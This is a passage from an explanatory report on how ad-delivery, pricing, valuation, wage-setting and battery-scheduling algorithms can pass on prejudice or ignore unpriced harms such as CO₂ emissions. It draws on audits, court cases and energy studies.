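A platform could defend itself by saying that more men are qualified for lumber work. If so, the skew may be legal, because American law allows employers to advertise according to genuine qualifications. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* avoids this problem by pairing jobs that need the same skills but have different workforces. At the pizza chain Domino's, 98% of delivery drivers were men, while more than half of the drivers for the grocery service Instacart were women. Since both jobs need the same skills, qualifications would give a platform no reason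 to show the two adverts to different people.

The second pair of adverts was for software engineering jobs at Nvidia, where 19% of employees were women, and Netflix, where women held 35% of technical jobs. The third was for sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealer. The researchers ran each pair at the same time to the same audience of North Carolina voters, on both Facebook and LinkedIn, and repeated each test with three different audiences.

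On Facebook, the advert from the employer or industry with more women reached a larger share of women in all nine tests. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests found no statistically significant difference, and the ninth found a barely significant one in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. The researchers could have missed a small skew on LinkedIn, because the samples were smaller and they had to infer each viewer's sex from their county, which LinkedIn didn't report for 31% to 44% of views. Still, LinkedIn also sells adverts by auction, so the large differences on Facebook don't seem to be an unavoidable result of auctions.

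Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked with Ali on the earlier Facebook experiments but not on this one, called the design "very clean" in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He accepted that someone could argue selling cars and selling jewellery take different skills, but he thought the difference between delivering pizza and groceries was negligible.

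The researchers first asked each platform to find people likely to apply. They then repeated the Facebook tests with an instruction to reach as many people as possible, a goal for which predicted clicks or applications shouldn't matter. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three tests for each kind of job still found a significant difference. Some judgement about who would find the advert relevant must therefore have affected delivery in another way. It plausibly did so through the quality part of Facebook's ranking formula, since Ali and colleagues quote Facebook as saying that this part covers how interesting a given user will find an advert.

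This design compares two adverts that face the same prices, so the effect of price cancels out and the test can't measure it. Suppose rivals' bids had made both the Domino's and the Instacart adverts reach 10 percentage points fewer women than they otherwise would have. The difference between the two adverts would have been the same, so the test would have missed the drop. Likewise, LinkedIn's good result shows that it treated paired adverts alike, but both adverts could still have reached too few women.

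European equality bodies have since ruled on this kind of sorting. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, as Dotto reported for CNN. The institute said that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. That October, France's Defender of Rights found that the system amounted to indirect discrimination based on sex, a ruling that Meta rejects, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Higher prices for women cannot by themselves explain the pattern in the Dutch case, where adverts for different jobs went to different sexes. A careers advert that reached too few women only because of rivals' bids would be a harder case, because every advert with the same bid would face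 the same disadvantage.

### Why outsiders struggle to separate price from prediction

Even with complete information, we could not always say how much of a skew is due to price. In the first worked example, a bid of 4 cents per view won 40% of the men and 20% of the women, so the audience was 67% male. An employer that offered $4 per click would make the same effective bid if the platform predicted that everybody had a 1% chance of clicking.

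Now suppose the platform thinks women are half as likely to click. The effective bid for a woman falls to 2 cents, the employer wins only 10% of the women, and its audience becomes 80% male. The table also gives the results if rivals bid no more for women than for men:

| | Same predicted click rate | Women predicted to click half as often |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals bid the same for both sexes | 50% men | 67% men |
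| Rivals bid up to twice as much for women | 67% men | 80% men |

Extra competition for women adds 17 percentage points to the men's share if the predictions are equal, but only 13 if they are not, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the 80% comes from price. The men's share in the table is 67% with either extra competition or unequal predictions alone, so the make-up of the audience isn't enough to identify the cause.

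Outside researchers can't see the bids and predictions treated as known in the table, so their best option is to run two adverts and compare them. Adverts sent to the same people may bid against each other, while those sent to separate groups may face different rival advertisers. Imana and colleagues used separate groups in their 2025 test of Meta's attempt to reduce skew, and they acknowledge that differences in competition could have affected the results. They repeated each comparison on three random audiences to reduce this risk.

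Researchers must also know who saw the advert, and platforms often don't tell them. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Heidemann, 2024) shows that guessing people's race or sex introduces errors that can hide a real skew. Heidemann proposes a correction that makes a skew easier to detect, but an auditor still has to find out what caused it.

### Larger and more realistic audits

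Two audits from 2026 looked at adverts that organisations had placed for their own purposes. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, analysed more than 110,000 adverts that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. Although none of these adverts targeted one sex, men accounted for 54.1% of the views, counting each person once per advert. Adverts from populist parties had a larger share of male viewers than the rest.

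The researchers estimated that men's share of views minus women's was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist adverts, after allowing for each advert's words and images, competition on the platform, timing, the ages it targeted and the country. Each point men gain is also a point women lose, so the populist adverts' audience was about 3.1 percentage points more male, which is the difference between 52% men and 55.1%.

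Adjusting statistically for competition is less convincing than running adverts against the same rivals, because it removes only the competition that the researchers measured. Differences between parties within a country are better evidence. In Sweden, men accounted for 71% of the views of far-right adverts, while women accounted for 56% of the views of far-left adverts. If showing adverts to Swedish women was more expensive, that would have pushed both parties' adverts towards men. Either the platform expected different people to be interested, or the parties picked different audiences by some means other than sex. Populist voters in Europe are more often men, so the platform could also have predicted interest correctly.

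Corpus and Koenecke studied a smaller case that bears more directly on price. An American state agency was using Google Search to advertise help for people starting businesses, and it wanted to reach men and women equally. It ran two campaigns for 31 weeks with the same adverts, search terms and daily budget. It told Google to maximize clicks in one campaign and conversions in the other. A conversion meant that a visitor went on to click a useful link on the agency's website.

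Among people whose sex Google had inferred, men accounted for 55% of the views in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. Men clicked on the advert more often, but women were slightly more likely to end up using the website. When the agency later ran separate campaigns for each sex, a thousand views cost more for women than for men under both goals.

If the higher price of reaching women were the only influence, both original campaigns should have leaned towards men, but only the one optimized for clicks did. In the one optimized for conversions, women's greater use of the website may have made them worth the extra cost. Corpus and Koenecke suggest the difference in click rates as one possible reason for the click campaign's skew, but say they can't isolate the cause because Google doesn't reveal how its bidding works. The price comparison also comes from a later six-week period, so prices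 may have been somewhat different during the original campaigns.

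## Do agents that set prices, wages and valuations pass on other people's prejudices?

Software that sets a price usually estimates what people will pay, so if prejudice lowers that amount, it also lowers the price. This is the undervaluation described earlier, in which a host, homeowner or worker may still get the booking, sale or job, but earns less from it.

It is fairly easy to show that a seller or an employer followed market prices, but much harder to show that prejudice affected those prices, because they also depend on quality, convenience and what else is available.

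### A stapler in Texas

In 2012, the Wall Street Journal found that Staples, an American office-supply chain, showed visitors to its website different prices for the same item. *How do we feel about "personalized pricing"?* (Seybold, 2012) quotes the example of a stapler that cost Kim Wamble $15.79 and Trude Frizzell, a few miles away, $14.29. The site appeared to estimate each visitor's location and charge less if a rival's shop was nearby.

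Staples set these prices itself, so it wasn't a price-taker, but nearby rivals limited what it could charge. A customer ten minutes from another stationery shop can go there if the website's price is too high, while one who lives an hour away will probably pay it.

The areas with discounts tended to have higher incomes, so the people who lost out were often poorer. This could happen without Staples knowing anybody's income. If rival chains had opened their shops where people had more money to spend, a pricing rule based on distance from those shops would have passed on the chains' earlier decisions.

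That explanation is a guess, because the Journal inferred the pricing rule from outside the company. Staples said its prices varied with several factors, including the cost of doing business. Other companies in the investigation gave similar answers, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*. Higher costs in remote areas could produce some of the same pattern. The evidence that Staples responded to nearby competition is reasonable, but none of it suggests prejudice at Staples or among its customers.

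### Airbnb guests and a race-blind tool

Prejudice is a more likely cause on Airbnb, where guests choose whose home to stay in and can usually see the host's photograph. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues studied about 9,000 properties in seven large American cities in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021), using software to judge each host's race from the photograph. White hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts, after allowing for observed differences in hosts, properties and locations.

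Airbnb then introduced Smart Pricing, an optional tool that recommends nightly rates to hosts. Among hosts who used it, the average rate fell by 5.7% and daily revenue rose by 8.6%, which implies roughly 15% more booked nights. The Rotman School of Management reports that Black hosts who adopted the tool gained $13.92 a night and white hosts $5.22. The $8.70 difference closed about 71% of the original gap, leaving around $3.50.

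The tool was race-blind, so a host's race didn't affect the rate it recommended, but that doesn't make the rate equally good for every host. Suppose two hosts, one white and one Black, rent out identical rooms. At $100 a night, the white host's room is booked half the time, and each extra dollar lowers that booking rate by half a percentage point. Some guests avoid Black hosts, so the Black host's booking rate is 20 percentage points lower at any price.

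The white host earns most by charging $100 and the Black host by charging $80. If there are nine white hosts for every Black host, a race-blind tool that maximizes their total revenue will set a price of $98 for both:

| Price | White host's revenue per day | Black host's revenue per day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $110 | $49.50 | $27.50 | $22.00 |
| The race-blind tool charges $98 for both | $49.98 | $30.38 | $19.60 |
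| Each charges their own best price ($100 and $80) | $50.00 | $32.00 | $18.00 |

If both hosts had been charging $110, the tool would help the Black host more, as Zhang and colleagues found on Airbnb. But a price of $98 is nearly ideal for the white host and $18 too high for the Black host, because most of the demand the tool responds to is for white hosts' rooms.

A tool that gave the Black host better advice would recommend a lower price than the white host's for an identical room. The Black host would earn more as a result, but guests' prejudice would now affect the price as well as the bookings. A pricing agent could do this without data on the host's race. If it adjusted each room's price according to that room's own bookings, it would gradually lower the price from $98, which left the room empty too often, to $80.

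American law prohibits building racial distinctions into such an algorithm, according to the Rotman School. But Zhang argued in INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* that taking race into account could raise revenue for both groups of hosts if they face different demand, as the data suggest. No price in the example closes the gap, though, because the tool can't stop guests from avoiding Black hosts.

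The revenue gap grew across all hosts, including those who never used the tool. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Black hosts being 41% less likely to adopt it, but the published averages suggest that this can't be the whole reason. If 20% of white hosts had adopted the tool, about 12% of Black hosts would have. Averaged over all hosts, the adopters' gains would come to $1.04 per white host and $1.64 per Black host, which would have narrowed the gap slightly. Perhaps hosts who kept their old prices lost bookings to those who had cut theirs, and a larger share of Black hosts had kept their old prices.

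An Airbnb spokesperson told Tech Brew (2021) that the number of active American listings using the tool had grown by more than 50% in three years and that the company planned to look at its use by perceived race.

There is fairly good evidence that guests' choices affected hosts' earnings, but it doesn't come from an experiment. The researchers could adjust only for differences they could see, so guests may have been responding to something else, such as how a listing was written.

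### House prices in Black neighbourhoods

An automated valuation model estimates what a home would sell for, largely from recent sales of similar homes nearby, so its estimates will include any discount that buyers apply to homes in Black neighbourhoods.

Perry (2019) presented the best-known estimate of this discount to the US Congress in *Know Your Price*. He and his colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the polling company Gallup compared neighbourhoods where half the residents were Black with those in the same metropolitan area that had few or no Black residents. Asking prices were 51% lower in the half-Black neighbourhoods. Homes in Black neighbourhoods tend to be smaller, so the gap per square foot was narrower, at 35%. It fell to 23% after the researchers adjusted for the housing itself and for neighbourhood features such as school test results, commuting times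 and the number of petrol stations. They estimated the loss at $48,000 per home, or $156 billion in total.

The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington research organisation, disputes that race explains the remaining 23%. *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions* (Peter, 2022) reports that the discount disappeared when the institute's researchers repeated the analysis with one added measure, the credit scores of each neighbourhood's residents. They also found similar price gaps between richer and poorer neighbourhoods with mostly or only white residents. Peter also asks why more Black buyers don't take advantage if homes in Black neighbourhoods are really underpriced by 23%.

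The Brookings researchers replied in the Brookings Institution's *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods*. They objected that the credit-score formula is secret and might include the share of Black residents. They also pointed out that people from elsewhere can buy homes in a neighbourhood, so its residents' finances needn't determine the price. When they tried other measures of residents' finances, they still found a discount:

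| What the researchers allowed for | Price difference in Black neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| Metropolitan area only | −51% |
| Size of the home | −35% |
| Features of the housing and the neighbourhood | −23% |
| The same features, in neighbourhoods with credit data (Peter) | −21.8% |
| The same features and residents' credit scores (Peter) | +0.3% |
| Other measures of residents' finances (Brookings) | −15% to −29% |

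Peter rejects the objection about secrecy, citing a Federal Reserve report that found credit-history scores don't serve as substitutes for race. Even so, adjusting for credit scores may be a mistake. A family whose house is worth less has less to borrow against when the car breaks down, so it may miss payments and end up with a lower score. Low house prices would then be partly causing low credit scores, and adjusting for the scores would hide some of the discount. If low scores instead mean that residents can't afford to maintain their homes, leaving them out would make the discount look too large. We can't tell from the neighbourhood averages which is happening.

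Peter and the Brookings researchers disagree less than you would expect from their two headline numbers, and mainly about whether prejudice among today's buyers lowers prices. Peter accepts that Black households' lower incomes and wealth reflect past racism and lingering bias, and the Brookings researchers say they don't know "with any precision" what causes the discount.

A survey that Perry cites addresses this more directly. Researchers asked people in Houston to imagine finding a house within their budget and close to work, and varied the neighbourhood's racial make-up, schools, crime and property values. Racial make-up strongly affected whether white respondents said they would buy, even when everything else was the same. The answers show a preference that could lower prices, but people don't always do what they say in surveys, and the survey didn't measure how much of the 23% comes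 from such preferences.

### What a valuation model inherits

Suppose a house in one neighbourhood sells for $300,000 and an identical house in a Black neighbourhood sells for 23% less, or $231,000. A model trained on sales in both neighbourhoods will value the second house at about $231,000, even without data on race, because its data include location. That is an accurate forecast of the price, but if prejudice caused the whole discount, the model's valuation would reproduce all of it.

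Hiding the location from the model wouldn't help the owner much. If it learned from equal numbers of sales in each neighbourhood, the model would value both houses at $265,500. The first owner might sell for $34,500 too little, while the second would ask $34,500 more than buyers had been paying and might wait months for an offer.

The owner in the Black neighbourhood loses money on a sale, and the buyer gets a cheaper house. An owner who doesn't sell can also lose, because a bank that lends up to 80% of a home's value would lend $240,000 against the first house and only $184,800 against the second.

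The model can also add to the loss. If one buyer would have paid $250,000 but the owner's selling agent relies on the estimate and accepts $231,000, the owner loses another $19,000. The sale then goes into the records the model uses for its next valuation.

A valuation model therefore combines learned bias with a price effect. It learns from records, as the health algorithm discussed earlier did, but its records are prices. If buyers stopped discounting homes in Black neighbourhoods, the model's estimates there would rise once it had learned from enough new sales.

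Comparing human appraisals with a model's valuations won't reveal a discount that both have copied from past sales. According to Peter, the mortgage company Fannie Mae compared appraisals for homeowners who were refinancing with automated valuations. Black borrowers' appraisals were only slightly lower, and how often homes were undervalued did not vary notably by race. That is some evidence that appraisers add little prejudice of their own. But if local buyers had already lowered the price by 23%, an appraiser and a model could both arrive at $231,000, and the comparison would show no difference.

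Freddie Mac, another mortgage company, compared appraisals with the prices buyers had agreed to pay. The Brookings Institution reports that the appraisal was below the agreed price for 7.4% of homes in white neighbourhoods and 12.5% in majority-Black ones. Appraisers seemed to be comparing homes in Black neighbourhoods with past sales whose prices were too low. Peter's institute attributes the difference mostly to inexperienced buyers, their finances and the types of loan they use, and argues that a low appraisal can save a buyer from overpaying. Either way, Freddie Mac's comparison uses market prices as the benchmark, so it can't detect prejudice in those prices.

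Automated valuations almost certainly reflect the discount in sale prices, because the models are designed to predict those prices. How much of that discount comes from prejudice is still disputed.

### Paying the going rate

Wages carry prejudice from one employer to another in much the same way. Suppose the bookkeepers with foreign accents from the earlier example can earn £15 an hour elsewhere, those with local accents can earn £18, and either would be worth £20 an hour to an employer. A cost-minimizing agent has to beat each worker's next-best offer, so it pays those with foreign accents slightly over £15 and those with local accents slightly over £18.

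The amount the agent pays a worker depends on what another employer would have paid, as in a second-price auction. The agent's principal makes about £3 an hour more from a bookkeeper with a foreign accent. By Becker's argument, competition for these workers should eventually raise their wages, but a single small employer has no reason to bid them up.

In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had profited from this kind of difference. Corning employed women to inspect glassware during the day. When it started inspecting at night in the 1920s, state laws barred women from working those hours, so it hired men. The men wouldn't accept the women's wages, and Corning paid them more for essentially the same work.

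The Court agreed that the pay difference came from the job market and said that taking advantage of it "may be understandable as a matter of economics". But it held that the difference became illegal once Congress required equal pay for equal work. The link between discrimination and the market wage is unusually clear here because the law had barred women from the night jobs.

### Shop workers and warehouse workers at Next

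British law also lets people compare different jobs if the work is of equal value. More than 3,500 shop workers at the clothing chain Next used it to claim the same pay as the company's warehouse workers. The shop staff were 77.5% women and the warehouse staff 52.8% men. Scottish Legal News' *Employment Appeal Tribunal allows Next’s appeal against equal pay claims* puts the difference in basic pay at 92p an hour. For a shop worker on the average of 14 hours a week, that is about £670 a year.

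The retailer Next based both rates on what other employers paid. The Employment Tribunal's *Reserved Judgment* (2024) found that sex had not influenced managers, consciously or unconsciously. They wanted enough staff for as little money as possible, and the tribunal thought they would have done the same whatever the mix of men and women. An AI agent told to minimize wages would have much the same goal.

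Next's warehouses had almost as many women as men, and in 2002 they had more women than men. But Next based its warehouse pay on rates in the wider market, where over 80% of workers in similar jobs were men.

It was harder to establish whether prejudice had caused the gap between shop and warehouse wages. Professor Bryson, an expert for the shop workers, argued that employers can pay less to people who need short hours close to home, many of whom are women. He also said that employers overlook skills they expect women to have naturally, such as dealing with customers, and that unions push up pay in some jobs. The tribunal found parts of this persuasive but was not satisfied that his explanations were probably right.

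Government policy had also affected the market rate. Another expert, Mr Miles, showed that the gap between typical shop and warehouse wages had shrunk from 23% to 10% over the claim period. He attributed this to the national minimum wage, which raised shop pay faster because more shop workers were near the minimum.

The workers didn't have to prove that prejudice had caused the gap. Under the Equality Act, once they showed that Next's reasons for the difference put women at a particular disadvantage, the company had to justify the difference as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Saving money alone doesn't count as a legitimate aim. In 2024, the tribunal decided that Next had no better reason than that for failing to pay shop workers more. It refused to treat market forces as a "trump card" because lower pay could then be "lawfully sustained in perpetuity", as quoted by the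 law firm TLT.

### The 2026 appeal

In September 2026, Mr Justice Bourne overturned the tribunal's decision on basic pay. According to his summary in Employment Cases Update's *1) Next Retail Ltd 2) Next Distribution Ltd v Thandi and others* (2026), the tribunal should have asked why Next paid warehouse workers more, not why it didn't raise shop workers' pay to match. Next needed the higher rate to recruit and keep warehouse staff, but not shop staff.

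Bourne accepted, however, that paying warehouse workers more simply because they tend to be paid more could embed discrimination. He also upheld the shop workers' claims on several other terms. According to Lewis Silkin's *Next successfully appeals equal pay ruling* (2026), Next had stopped paying shop staff for their rest breaks to help fund a rise in the minimum wage, and had ended their night premium an hour earlier to save money. Warehouse staff kept the better terms, and Next couldn't justify the difference.

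A wage-minimizing agent would probably do both what the judge accepted and what he rejected. It would pay warehouse workers more only when it couldn't recruit them for less, which is close to the justification that succeeded. It would also stop paying for rest breaks once it found that enough shop staff would stay without the money. Lewis Silkin advises employers to keep evidence of a clear business reason for each difference in pay. If the agent's log showed only that it had found the lowest wage people would accept, an employer might be able to use it to explain the warehouse rate, but the log would also be evidence that the agent cut rest-break pay purely to save money.

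The shop workers' lawyers, Leigh Day, object to the ruling on basic pay in *Appeal Tribunal leaves core equal pay findings intact* (2026). They argue that if employers can justify unequal pay by showing that they pay market rates, the market conditions that cause the discrimination become its legal justification. The ruling leaves this problem partly unsolved, because a shortage of warehouse workers explains why Next had to pay them more, but not why other employers had been able to hire shop workers for less. The lawyers said they would appeal. Tesco, a supermarket chain, was also using market rates to defend its pay before a tribunal in May 2026, in a case where Leigh Day (2026) represents more than 16,000 shop workers.

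## What happens when the market price leaves out a harm?

House buyers' prejudices change the prices an agent receives, but pollution often doesn't, as with the haulier's diesel lorries. Battery software is good for studying this kind of unpriced harm because we can measure its objective, the prices it responds to and the carbon dioxide (CO₂) that results.

A battery's software typically buys electricity when prices are low, then sells it or uses it in place of grid power when prices are high. The battery itself emits nothing, but power stations generate more when it charges and less when it discharges. Engineers call the power station that adjusts its output the *marginal* generator. Wind and solar farms are usually already producing all they can, so a battery that starts charging normally makes a coal or gas plant generate more, as Scientific American's *Study Indicates Bulk Energy Storage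 Would Increase Total U.S. Electricity System Emissions* explains.

### One charging cycle

Suppose coal plants supply any extra electricity at night, when the price is $25 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and gas plants supply it in the afternoon, when the price is $50. *What happens to electricity system emissions when we add energy storage?* (Hittinger, 2018) gives average American emission rates of 950 kg of CO₂ per MWh for coal and 500 kg for gas. The battery has a *round-trip efficiency* of 75%, meaning it returns three quarters of the electricity it takes in.

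To deliver 1 MWh in the afternoon, the battery has to buy 1.33 MWh at night. That costs $33.33, and the sale brings in $50, so the owner earns $16.67. The coal plant emits 1,267 kg more and the gas plant emits 500 kg less, a net increase of 767 kg. Of this, 450 kg comes from replacing gas with coal and 317 kg from generating the electricity that the battery loses.

Arciniegas and Hittinger's *Tradeoffs between revenue and emissions in energy storage operation* uses a US government estimate that each tonne of CO₂ causes $36 of damage. At that rate, the cycle causes about $28 of damage and earns $17.

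The result depends on which generators are marginal. The table shows what happens for each MWh delivered:

| Marginal when charging | Marginal when discharging | Emissions added | Emissions avoided | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (950 kg per MWh) | Gas (500 kg) | 1,267 kg | 500 kg | +767 kg |
| Gas (500 kg) | Gas (500 kg) | 667 kg | 500 kg | +167 kg |
| Efficient gas (350 kg) | Old gas (600 kg) | 467 kg | 600 kg | −133 kg |
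| Solar power that would go to waste (0 kg) | Gas (500 kg) | 0 kg | 500 kg | −500 kg |

If the prices were $25 and $50 in all four cases, the owner would earn $16.67 each time, and software that uses only price data would treat the cases the same.

At 75% efficiency, a battery cycle makes money if the buying price is less than 75% of the selling price. It cuts emissions if the emission rate when charging is less than 75% of the rate when discharging. A profitable cycle therefore also cuts emissions when the cheap hours are clean enough to make up for the battery's losses. This is more likely on a grid that runs on gas and renewables, because inefficient gas plants burn more fuel per MWh, which makes their power both more expensive and dirtier. When coal is cheaper than gas, a profitable cycle can raise emissions, because coal emits nearly twice as much per MWh.

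### Bulk storage on a coal-heavy grid

Eric Hittinger and Inês Azevedo, who worked at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and Carnegie Mellon respectively, published the best-known study of this problem in 2015. They looked at large energy storage plants, such as those that pump water uphill into a reservoir. They used electricity prices from 20 parts of the United States to work out when a plant would charge and discharge to earn the most. They then estimated which generators would respond in each hour.

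Storage added an average of 260 kg of CO₂ for every MWh it delivered, according to RIT's *Researchers release findings on energy storage* (2015). That is well below the 767 kg in the coal example, presumably because coal wasn't always marginal when the plants charged. When the researchers varied round-trip efficiency from 60% to 100%, only storage that lost no energy could reduce emissions. Azevedo concluded that for storage "the economic and environmental effects are opposed".

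Storing power from a solar farm doesn't necessarily reduce emissions. In an example from Hittinger, a farm produces 100 MWh at noon. If it sends the power straight to the grid, a generator that emits 500 kg of CO₂ per MWh cuts its output, which saves 50 tonnes. If the farm stores the power until 5 p.m., only 80 MWh comes back out. That power displaces a slightly dirtier generator, at 550 kg per MWh, but saves only 44 tonnes. Storage does better if the grid can't take the solar power at noon and would have wasted it.

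The 2015 results describe a grid with more coal and less surplus solar power than today's, but the problem has persisted. *Private and External Costs and Benefits of Replacing High-Emitting Peaker Plants* examines batteries that replace plants that run only when demand is high. It finds that charging the batteries raises emissions elsewhere by more than discharging them saves, even before counting the emissions from making the batteries.

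### California's subsidized batteries

California's Self-Generation Incentive Program pays homes and businesses to install batteries, partly to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. At first the batteries increased emissions. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Requirements* (2019), the first evaluation to measure the increase put it at about 74 tonnes a year. Batteries at businesses added 726 tonnes in 2016 and 1,436 tonnes in 2017, and home batteries added another 116 tonnes in 2017.

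Electricity tariffs were a large part of the reason. Many businesses pay a charge based on their highest demand in the month. Their batteries therefore discharged during a spike and recharged straight afterwards, according to *SGIP Greenhouse Gas Rules* (2019), a factsheet from CALSSA, the state's solar and storage trade association. This lowered the bill, but it wasted electricity and didn't move demand to a cleaner time of day. Other tariffs charged a high price from noon, although on some summer days the grid was under most strain between 5 and 8 p.m.

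Itron's *2016 SGIP Advanced Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* (2017) shows how much the objective mattered. The evaluators simulated the program's batteries three times, with perfect scheduling, to minimize customers' bills, the grid's costs or CO₂ emissions:

| What the batteries minimized | Customers' bills | Grid costs | CO₂ emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | −$4.9 million | +$20,000 | +1,419 tonnes |
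| Grid costs | +$20.8 million | −$5.1 million | −448 tonnes |
| Emissions | +$28.4 million | +$50,000 | −18,804 tonnes |

Running the batteries to minimize electricity bills raised emissions, while running them to minimize the grid's costs cut emissions slightly. So the tariffs misstated the cost of electricity, in addition to leaving out most of the cost of pollution.

Switching from the schedule with the lowest bills to the one with the lowest emissions would have cost customers $33.3 million, or about $1,650 for each tonne of CO₂ avoided. The same switch would have added only about $30,000 to the grid's costs, or $1.50 a tonne, so most of the customers' loss came from the tariffs. Compared with the schedule that was best for the grid, though, cutting emissions as far as possible cost about $280 a tonne.

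### The greenhouse gas signal

In 2019 the Commission ordered a public data feed that gives the marginal emission rate every five minutes. The method uses the current wholesale price of electricity, the price of gas and a gas plant's other costs to calculate how efficient the plant would have to be to sell at the wholesale price, and from that how much CO₂ it would emit. When the electricity price is too low for any gas plant to be marginal, the feed records a rate of zero. So wholesale prices already contained useful information about emissions, but customers' tariffs didn't reflect it.

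The CPUC also tied businesses' subsidies to emissions. From April 2020, a new commercial battery had to cut emissions by 5 kg a year for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of capacity. It would lose $1 of subsidy for every kilogram it fell short, up to that year's full payment. A 600 kWh battery had to save 3,000 kg, so if it saved only 1,000 kg it could lose $2,000. The penalty amounts to a carbon price of $1,000 a tonne up to the target and nothing beyond it. New home batteries had no such penalty, but their owners generally had to join a tariff with prices that varied by time of day.

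CPUC's *2024 SGIP Impact Evaluation* found that the program's batteries reduced emissions by 28,433 tonnes in 2024. Home batteries reduced emissions by an average of 19 kg per kWh of capacity, up from 4 kg in 2019. Commercial batteries averaged 10 kg, up from 5 kg in 2023.

It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from the signal. Home batteries were already reducing emissions in 2019, before the new rules took effect. The evaluators attributed much of the later progress among businesses to more batteries charging from on-site solar panels and discharging in the evening. The expensive hours in tariffs had also begun to shift to 4–9 p.m., and for years a federal tax credit required batteries to charge mostly from renewable sources.

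The average also includes home batteries that still raise emissions. Batteries that charged from their home's solar panels cut emissions by 22 kg per kWh. Those that charged overnight in homes with panels added 5 kg, and those in homes without panels added 7 kg. The batteries that charged overnight in homes with panels also saved their owners the most money, at $33 per kWh of capacity. Similar batteries that shifted power to expensive hours but charged from the panels saved $21.

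Charging an average 19 kWh home battery overnight was worth about $230 more a year. The evaluators suggest that owners may be using cheap overnight rates meant for electric cars. Among batteries in homes with solar panels, the share charging overnight had doubled in a year to 6%. A bill-minimizing agent would probably find the same opportunity.

### Scheduling by price and by carbon

Recent studies add emissions to the scheduling software's objective and measure the effect. *Emission-Aware Operation of Electrical Energy Storage Systems* (2025) compares a battery that responds only to Canada's carbon price of $80 a tonne with one that responds to both the carbon price and the electricity price. The battery that responded only to the carbon price cut emissions effectively but missed profitable trades, while the one that responded to both prices earned the most revenue and cut emissions moderately.

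*Carbon-Aware Joint Resource and Energy Scheduling for Cellular Base Stations* (2026) covers batteries at mobile phone masts. On a summer day, larger batteries reduced emissions, and reduced them more when the objective included a carbon price. On a spring day, the carbon price made little difference, and the batteries charged mainly around midday, when electricity prices were negative.

The size of the carbon price mattered too. When it was low, the electricity price still determined the schedule. Emissions fell as the carbon price rose towards $300 a tonne, but raising it further to $1,000 reduced them by at most another 1.1 percentage points, because the batteries had already moved nearly all the charging they could.

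Data centres can shift their demand in a similar way by delaying computing work or sending it to another site. But the software needs the right measure of carbon. Many companies use a region's average emissions per MWh, which can make a shift that raises emissions look like a saving. Suppose a region gets 80% of its power from nuclear plants and 20% from coal at night, but 40% from nuclear and 60% from gas in the afternoon. Average emissions are 190 kg per MWh at night and 300 kg in the afternoon, so a data centre that moves 1 MWh of work from the afternoon to the night would report a saving of 110 kg. But if coal plants (950 kg per MWh) respond to changes in demand at night and gas plants (500 kg per MWh) respond in the afternoon, the move adds 450 kg.

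*Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* (2026), by researchers at Google and Electric Power Engineers, warns that scheduling by regional averages can raise a grid's emissions. In their simulations, moving work to places where power was cheaper and greener was more effective. Moving work between two places could save 70% more CO₂ than only changing the time of day it ran at each.

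Marginal emissions rates seem to be a reliable guide, at least in simulation. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) scheduled eight data centres by the marginal rate at each site, then recalculated how the whole grid would respond. The recalculated saving was close to 90% of the predicted one. A very large shift in demand could change which generators are marginal, so predictions might become less accurate as more data centres use the same method.

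### Correct the price or correct the agent?

An economist might say that batteries don't need cleverer software to account for emissions. If power stations had to pay for the damage their CO₂ does, electricity prices would include it, and a battery could go back to following price alone. Arciniegas and Hittinger make this argument and consider a carbon price on power plants far more realistic than special rules for batteries. Goteti, Hittinger and Williams (2017), in *How Much Wind and Solar Are Needed to Realize Emissions Benefits*, likewise conclude that a carbon price on generators would make storage carbon neutral without adding wind or solar.

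In the coal example, a carbon price of $36 a tonne would raise the night price from $25 to $59.20 and the afternoon price from $50 to $68. Delivering 1 MWh would then cost $78.93 and bring in $68, a loss of $10.93, so the battery would stay idle. Software that used the old prices but subtracted $36 for each tonne of emissions it added would calculate the same loss and also leave the battery idle.

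The carbon price can also change which plants run first, which the battery's software can't do. Above about $56 a tonne, the coal plant in the example costs more to run than the gas plant. The grid would then use gas first, if it had enough, and coal only when demand was high. Every MWh that switched from coal to gas would cut emissions by 450 kg, whatever the battery did. At $150 a tonne, the battery would be worth running again, to store gas power at night and replace coal power in the afternoon. If only the battery's software used the $150 price, the battery would stay idle, because coal would still be marginal at night.

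The effect of leaving the harm from carbon emissions out of the price depends on the grid. *The role of energy storage in deep decarbonization of electricity production* estimates that a high enough carbon tax could have cut Texas's 2012 power emissions by 24% just by changing which plants ran. In California, where the fossil-fuel plants had very similar emission rates, the estimated cut was 0.2%.

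A carbon price is therefore the better remedy where one is available, but it has to be high enough and reach the agent. When California's subsidized batteries were raising emissions, the state had a carbon price of around $12 a tonne, a third of the $36 damage estimate, and the fixed tariffs didn't reflect hourly changes in emissions. A price on CO₂ also doesn't cover other pollutants. The 2015 study found that storage increased nitrogen oxide and sulfur dioxide pollution too, which harms people near power plants.

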